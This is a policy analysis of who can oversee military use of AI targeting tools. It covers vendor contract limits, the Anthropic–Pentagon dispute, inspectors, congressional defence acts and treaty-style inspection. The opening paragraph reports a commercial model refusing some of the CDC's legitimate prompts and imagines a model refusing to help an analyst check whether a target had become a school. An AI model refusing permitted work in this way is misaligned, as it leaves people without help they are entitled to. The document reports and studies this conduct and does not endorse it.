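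Models also refuse requests they should allow. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which rejected some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners worked on a fix. In a targeting cell, a model trained to avoid the topic of air strikes might refuse to help an analyst check whether an old target had become a school.

A model that writes software may have no chance to refuse how that software is later used. The Justice Department told Lin's court that the first designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a Pentagon national security system, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Once installed, that software runs without Claude, and Anthropic would have no technical means of learning what it does.

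### The memorandum's contract rules

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, the June 2026 order that also required the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09, turned the government's position in this dispute into contract rules. It limits vendors' freedom to disable or alter AI systems the government is using and provides for terminating contracts with companies that repeatedly restrict government use.

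There is a good reason for the limit on disabling systems: a supplier that switched off a model during an attack could leave soldiers without warning of an ambush, or a crew without the software that had just identified a clinic. The limit also need not prevent checking, because reading a log does not disable or alter anything.

But it weakens what a supplier can do about a breach. OpenAI says it could terminate its contract if the government broke the terms, and that it can update its classifiers. If the memorandum's rules apply to that agreement, an update that blocks a new military use might count as altering the system. The rule on repeated restrictions could matter even more. If a built-in refusal counts as a restriction, the rule would give the government a reason to drop a supplier whose model consistently refused to cross a red line, but not one that only published its red lines on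 its website.

### Who decides, and who vouches

The argument for leaving military use to elected governments is strong. Voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of an AI company. If each supplier set its own rules, the same order might work on one unit's software and fail on another's. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objected to a vendor that "reserves control over lawful military uses" after the military has come to depend on it. The appeals court majority similarly held that the president and the defense secretary must decide how to balance the risks.

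Amodei mostly agrees with this. His best reply is that the company that trains a model has seen how it fails, and may reasonably refuse to sell it for a job it cannot do. Refusing is not much of a veto if the customer can buy elsewhere, as Hegseth said he could, but it comes closer to one when a single supplier's model is already built into systems being used in a war. Anthropic also argues that the appeals court's ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A government can choose its weapons, but it does not obviously have the right to blacklist firms that decline to make them.

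Even if the government should set every limit, that does not mean suppliers should assure the public that the limits hold. Amodei wrote that Anthropic "will not knowingly provide" a product that endangers American troops and civilians, but a company that cannot see how customers use its product will seldom know whether it endangers them. OpenAI went further and wrote that it was "confident" its models could not power autonomous weapons. Readers may take such statements as independent confirmation of what the Pentagon says, even though the supplier is largely relying on the Pentagon's word.

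A contractual ban is worth keeping even if nobody can check compliance, because it gives a military lawyer something to cite and may matter in court if a breach comes out years later. The supplier can still describe the ban accurately. A company in Anthropic's former position could say, "Our contract forbids this use, and we cannot see whether the customer complies." A supplier that runs its own servers could say, "We found no request to direct a weapon, but we cannot see what the customer does with our answers."

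## Who can inspect the records and the systems

AI suppliers see too little of how an armed force uses their models to vouch for that use, so an effective check has to come from people who can inspect the force's records. Military lawyers, weapons testers, inspectors general, state auditors and legislators can all do this to some extent. In the United States, the officials who see the most answer to the defense secretary, and the more independent ones usually get involved late. Several inspectors together might provide enough scrutiny, though no single one would.

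| Inspector | Access | Independence | Expertise | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons lawyers | Design and test files, before a weapon enters service | Low, since they advise the force that wants the weapon | Law, seldom software | Can withhold legal approval |
| Pentagon test office | The department's test data | Moderate, since it reports to the defense secretary and to Congress | Testing and statistics | Can hold up full production of major weapons |
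| Pentagon inspector general | Nearly all records, unless the secretary objects | Moderate, since the president can dismiss the inspector | Investigation | Can subpoena contractors' documents but only recommend changes |
| Government Accountability Office | Most records, with exceptions for intelligence | High, since it works for Congress | Auditing, with some AI specialists | Can sue for records but only recommend changes |
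| Congress | Whatever the Pentagon sends or a subpoena extracts | High, if the majority wants to look | Mostly borrowed | Subpoenas, laws and money |
| Treaty inspectors | Whatever a treaty allows, after notice | High | Whatever the treaty body hires | None until a treaty exists |
| Campaign groups | Public sources, wreckage and witnesses | High | Weapons and local knowledge | None |

### Lawyers and testers

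Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each party to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party, but the Pentagon has reviewed its weapons for legality since 1974. The lawyers who do these reviews see a weapon early enough to change it. They could, for instance, refuse to approve a drone until the army had written down limits on the area and time in which it could operate.

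But the protocol does not require states to publish their reviews or share them with each other. A state may also argue that software that only nominates targets is neither a weapon nor a means of warfare, so it needs no review. That argument seems weak for a program that influences who gets killed, but nobody outside the state can make it reconsider. Even if outsiders could read a review, it would contain the lawyers' judgment of whether people could use the weapon lawfully, while a claim of human involvement is about what people actually did.

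Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983 because members did not trust the armed services to evaluate their own weapons. Its director has access to the department's records, reports to Congress every year, and must report on realistic trials before a major weapon goes into full production. The office would be the natural choice to run seeded tests on the people who use a new targeting tool, because it has experience designing trials that a weapon can fail.

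The office now has far fewer people to do this. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it cut from 94 staff to 46: 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive. He argued that the office duplicated other work and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. The Arms Control Association reported in July 2026 that the Pentagon's latest budget request would also cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Proposals published by the House Armed Services Committee would catalogue test facilities across the country and allow regional test hubs. That might make it easier to find a test site, but the office would still need people to plan the trials and judge the results.

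### Inspectors general and the GAO

The Pentagon's inspector general investigates waste, fraud and misconduct in the department and can demand almost any of its records. The office can also subpoena documents from contractors, including AI companies. The inspector general is probably the American official best placed to check targeting records routinely, because the office's staff have clearance and do not take orders from the commanders they investigate.

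The defense secretary can still stop an investigation that involves operational plans or intelligence, as long as Congress is told why. The president can also dismiss the inspector general. In January 2025, Trump dismissed the inspector general and more than a dozen others at other agencies without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

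An inspector's right to see records is also of little use if nobody kept them. In 2025 the office investigated Hegseth's use of the messaging app Signal to share details of strikes in Yemen. Hegseth declined an interview and sent a written statement. The app had automatically deleted some of the messages, so the investigators relied partly on a copy that *The Atlantic* had published.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, is more independent. The president cannot dismiss its head, who serves a 15-year term. The GAO can sue an agency that withholds records, but not for records about activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence. Because targeting relies heavily on intelligence, the Pentagon could use this exception to withhold much of what an auditor would want.

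The GAO published an accountability framework for AI in 2021, with questions and audit procedures on governance, data, performance and monitoring. One of its practices is to have procedures for human supervision of the system. A GAO auditor could check whether a targeting unit has such procedures and follows them, but the framework lets each agency decide how much supervision is enough.

The GAO's work on military AI has mostly dealt with management. In 2022 it reported that the Pentagon had counted at least 685 AI projects, excluding classified ones. In 2023 it found that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on buying AI. These findings concern a much earlier stage than a strike. But an inspector needs a complete list of systems to pick some at random, and the Pentagon's list was evidently incomplete.

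### What Congress has enacted

Congress has used the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy law, to learn more about autonomous weapons. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes the main provisions now in force.

| Law | What the Pentagon must do | What the law leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2024 act | Brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09, with reasons | Any duty to tell the public |
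| Fiscal year 2025 act | Report every year through 2029 on approving and deploying lethal autonomous weapons | Software that only nominates targets |
| Fiscal year 2026 act, section 1061 | Notify the committees of each waiver of the directive within 30 days, giving the reason, the system and the expected duration | Weapons that are exempt and so need no waiver |
| Fiscal year 2026 act, section 1533 | Create a standard way to assess AI models by June 2027 and assess major systems by January 2028 | Any minimum standard of performance |
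| Fiscal year 2026 act, section 1535 | Set up a committee on advanced AI, which must report by January 31, 2027, including on guardrails for human decision-making | Dedicated staff or money |

Section 1061 is the most useful of these to an auditor. The directive lets officials waive senior review without telling anyone outside the department, but Section 1061 now requires the department to notify Congress. The notice must be unclassified, although the Pentagon may add a classified annex. The 2024 provision matters now because Trump ordered a new version of the directive in June. If Hegseth has issued one, the committees should have heard about it within 30 days, even if the public has not.

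Section 1533 could apply to targeting software, but it defines a "major" system as one with at least 500 users a year, and a tool for nominating targets at one headquarters might have 60. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have few users, and they suggest that Congress ask how the Pentagon plans to assess those systems.

None of the enacted provisions they describe requires the Pentagon to record who approved a particular target. Members of Congress may therefore learn that the Pentagon has waived a weapon's review but be unable to find out how the weapon was later used.

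### What Congress is still considering

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 act would go further. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would require systems to record the data and logic behind target selection, let operators supervise and stop them, and give operators adequate monitoring data. It would write the senior review into law and set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The test office would have to ensure that the systems work as expected against enemies who adapt. The draft would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

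The repository may be the best idea in the draft, because near misses happen much more often than disasters and testers could turn them into planted errors. It is unclear whether officers would report their own near misses. The draft also gives the test office more work just as the Pentagon proposes to cut most of its funding.

None of this was law by December 3, 2026. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The Senate version failed a procedural vote on July 14 by 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed (LegiScan, 2026, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*). Democrats, who had written most of the AI text, blocked the bill in protest at the war in Iran, and their objections had little to do with AI (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*).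 Senate leaders now hope to attach the defence bill to a spending measure before government funding runs out on December 11 (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*).

Others want Congress to do more. In October, *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, recommended "robust guardrails" in the 2027 act so that the Pentagon upholds safety, ethics and its legal obligations as it develops AI-enabled capabilities. Just Security had argued in July that the proposals before Congress left important gaps in protecting civilians. A separate bipartisan Senate bill would create new reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). These reports would at least give Congress a source of information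 other than the Pentagon.

Someone would have to check compliance with each of these rules, and Congress has limited means of forcing the Pentagon to cooperate. *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* (Cassidy and Swick, 2026) explains that Congress cannot legally enforce its requirements against a disobedient executive and has to use its control of funding, hearings or impeachment. The administration has already disputed some of the limits in the 2026 act.

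Congress can press for information by restricting small amounts of funding. The Senate draft reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) would limit the Air Force secretary's travel funds until Congress receives a briefing on a laboratory project. Congress could set the same limit when a waiver notice is late or a report on autonomous weapons is missing. The penalty would be mild, but officials would notice it quickly.

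### Inspection between states

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how foreign inspectors can enter a secret site without learning all its secrets. Any party may request a "challenge inspection" of a place where it suspects a breach. The inspected state then negotiates *managed access*, under which it may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and limit chemical analysis to testing for banned substances. It may also limit inspectors to a number of buildings that they choose at random. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in another way.

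Many of these measures would suit a targeting centre. Inspectors could choose 20 engagements at random from a list of coded numbers, and the state could cover any part of a screen that would identify an informant. However, the inspected state is also allowed to log off its computers, which makes sense in a chemical factory but would hide most of the evidence about AI.

Delays in access would also matter more for software than for chemical weapons. A state may delay entry to the site until 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country. Nerve agents and their breakdown products can leave traces for years, but a technician could replace a drone's software well within that time. The procedure is also largely untested, because no party is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997.

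The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines works without an inspectorate. States report every year on their stockpiles and clearance. Researchers from the campaign that promoted the treaty compare those reports with evidence from deminers, hospitals and journalists, and publish their findings annually in *Landmine Monitor*. Outside monitoring can expose violations even against a government's wishes. Human Rights Watch and others documented mines laid near Sana'a during Yemen's 2011 uprising, and in 2013 the Yemeni government admitted a violation.

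Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) treats both treaties as models for a treaty on autonomous weapons and argues that clear prohibitions make monitoring and enforcement easier. The argument works best for mines, because a newly laid mine in a country that has banned them is evidence of a breach. Investigators can tell from a missile fragment who made the missile, but not whether an officer examined the target or approved a list of 240 targets without reading it.

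Campaign groups can still count and date strikes, record deaths, and compare their counts with any that a government publishes. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) mentions that states that want a treaty could also follow the landmine example and negotiate outside the UN. The United States and Russia would probably not join such a treaty, so its inspectors would have no right to visit two of the countries that most need inspecting.

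### Software that changes between visits

An inspector who arrives on Wednesday may not see the software used in a strike on Monday. The strike may have involved another model, or the same model with a lower threshold for classifying an object as a launcher. Every inspector therefore depends on decision records that identify the version and settings in use, and on hashes that an outsider received before anyone had a reason to change those records.

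The weapons lawyers could approve a range of settings in advance and list the changes that require a new review. The list would include adding a type of target but not changing the colour of a button. The test office could keep 2,000 recorded cases that every new version of the software must pass before installation. A computer could run them in minutes. The office should keep some of the cases secret, because engineers who know them all may tune the software to pass.

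The inspector general could arrive unannounced, copy the running software and compare its hash with that of the approved version. GAO audits often take a year or more, so GAO auditors would do better to examine the procedure for changing software than any one version. Congress could require a quarterly count of software changes and the reviews they led to. Foreign inspectors would arrive too late to see the original software, so they would have to rely on sealed records such as the glass box. Campaign groups could do very little to check the software, though they might notice a sudden change in the pattern of strikes.

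### Sampling, reviews and published totals

A practical system could give each of these inspectors the job that suits it, in three tiers.

In routine sampling, cleared inspectors from outside the chain of command examine a random selection of decisions every month. In the United States, they could work for the inspector general. The GAO should re-examine some of the same records each year, as New York's comptroller did with the hiring audits.

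A credible report of civilian deaths would trigger a mandatory review, whether it came from a foreign government, a monitoring group or anyone else. The unit would have 24 hours to preserve its records and a copy of the software. The inspectors would have 90 days to report, and the ministry would then publish a summary. A fixed deadline would make it harder to hold a report back until after an election, as the Pentagon reportedly planned to do with its report on Minab.

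*Published totals.* Every quarter the ministry publishes the number of engagements, the share that a person individually approved, and the number of waivers. Once a year it adds the results of seeded tests. Inspectors certify the figures before publication. In an invented example, a ministry reports 2,140 engagements for the quarter. Officers individually approved 2,033 of them, or 95%, and the other 107 were automatic shots by ships' defences. The ministry granted one waiver, and its reviewers caught 246 of the 300 errors planted in that year's tests.

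If monitors had counted 3,000 strikes in the same quarter, the ministry would have to explain the difference. It would also have to explain a fall in individual approval from 95% to 70%. Neither would prove wrongdoing, but legislators would know what to ask about.

Inspecting a sample of decisions would not take long. If the invented army runs one shift of 240 nominations a day, it makes 7,200 decisions in 30 days. Reviewing a random sample of 60, at 15 minutes each, would take 15 hours. That sample would very likely include a breach if 5% of the decisions broke the rules, but would have only about a 26% chance of including one if 0.5% did. Inspectors should therefore have a computer check all 7,200 records for breaches that can be identified without judgement, such as approvals less than three minutes apart, and spend their own time on the images and reports.

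### Inspecting one shift of 240 nominations

Suppose the inspectors choose one shift to study closely. The army has now adopted the seven testable rules, and two officers share the 240 nominations.

| What the inspector pulls | What it can show |
|---|---|
| All 240 decision records and the hash deposited with an outsider | Whether anyone changed or removed a record |
| The launchers' logs and a count of the remaining missiles | Whether a missile flew without approval |
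| The duty roster and training files | Whether the approvers had the required rank and course |
| The software's hash and every change of settings | Whether the unit ran the approved version, and who changed it |
| Saved screens for 60 random decisions | Whether the evidence supported what the officer approved |
| Every refusal, with later strikes at the same place | Whether refusals held |
| Every order suspending the rules | How many launches took place under an exception |
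| The two officers' latest seeded-test results | How many of the software's errors they usually catch |

The shift ran from 06:00 to 14:00, and its records list 120 nominations before 11:20 and 120 after. The rate doubled because a technician lowered the software's confidence threshold from 80% to 60% at 11:20. The settings log recorded the change, which took less than a minute.

Each officer then received 60 nominations in 160 minutes, or one every two minutes and 40 seconds, but the rules require at least three minutes before an approval. They could keep up only by rejecting some nominations quickly, leaving some for the next shift or breaking the rule. The whole-shift average would not show the problem, because 120 reviews of three minutes fit into six hours. The inspector would therefore take extra records from after 11:20 and ask who had authorised the change. She would also ask the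 test office whether it had ever tested the officers at a threshold of 60%.

This would take several days, so inspectors could not do it for every shift, but the officers would not know in advance which shift the inspectors would choose.

### What has to stay secret

Defence ministries can reasonably object that inspection would expose sources, tactics and weaknesses. The objection is much stronger for some data than for others.

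| Data | Who could see it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Images, intercepted messages and informants' reports | Cleared inspectors | They could reveal a source who is still in danger |
| Model files, thresholds and missile profiles | Cleared inspectors | An enemy could design around them |
| Names of the approving officers | Cleared inspectors and courts | Publication could put the officers at risk |
| The time and place of a strike | The public after a year, or sooner if civilians died | The people it hit already know |
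| Expiry times for approvals in a finished operation | The public after a delay | The army can change them before the next operation |
| Engagements, individual approvals and exceptions | The public every quarter | Totals disclose little about any one target |
| Number of waivers | The public every quarter | Congress already requires unclassified notices |
| Seeded-test results | The public once a year, for the whole force | Results for one unit could show an enemy where to send decoys |

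Totals can still reveal sensitive information. If a force carried out only three engagements in a quarter, readers might be able to identify a particular raid from the figures, so the ministry should combine them with the next quarter's. A steep fall in seeded-test scores might encourage an enemy to use more decoys, but the army would have had months to retrain its reviewers before the figures came out.

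Britain already inspects its intelligence agencies in roughly this way. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, sends security-cleared inspectors to examine how the agencies use their surveillance powers, and publishes an annual report that includes the number of warrants. In 2019 the commissioner found serious failings in how MI5 stored intercepted data. Targeting decisions are made faster than decisions about warrants and are more deadly, but the intelligence behind them is no more secret.

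The United States has also published totals on its use of lethal force. Under an order that President Barack Obama signed in 2016, the government disclosed 473 counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities between 2009 and 2015, and estimated that they had killed 64 to 116 non-combatants. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which had kept its own count, put civilian deaths at 380 to 801. The official total gave outsiders a specific figure to challenge. President Donald Trump revoked the reporting requirement with his own order in 2019, which would have been harder if Congress had written the requirement into law.
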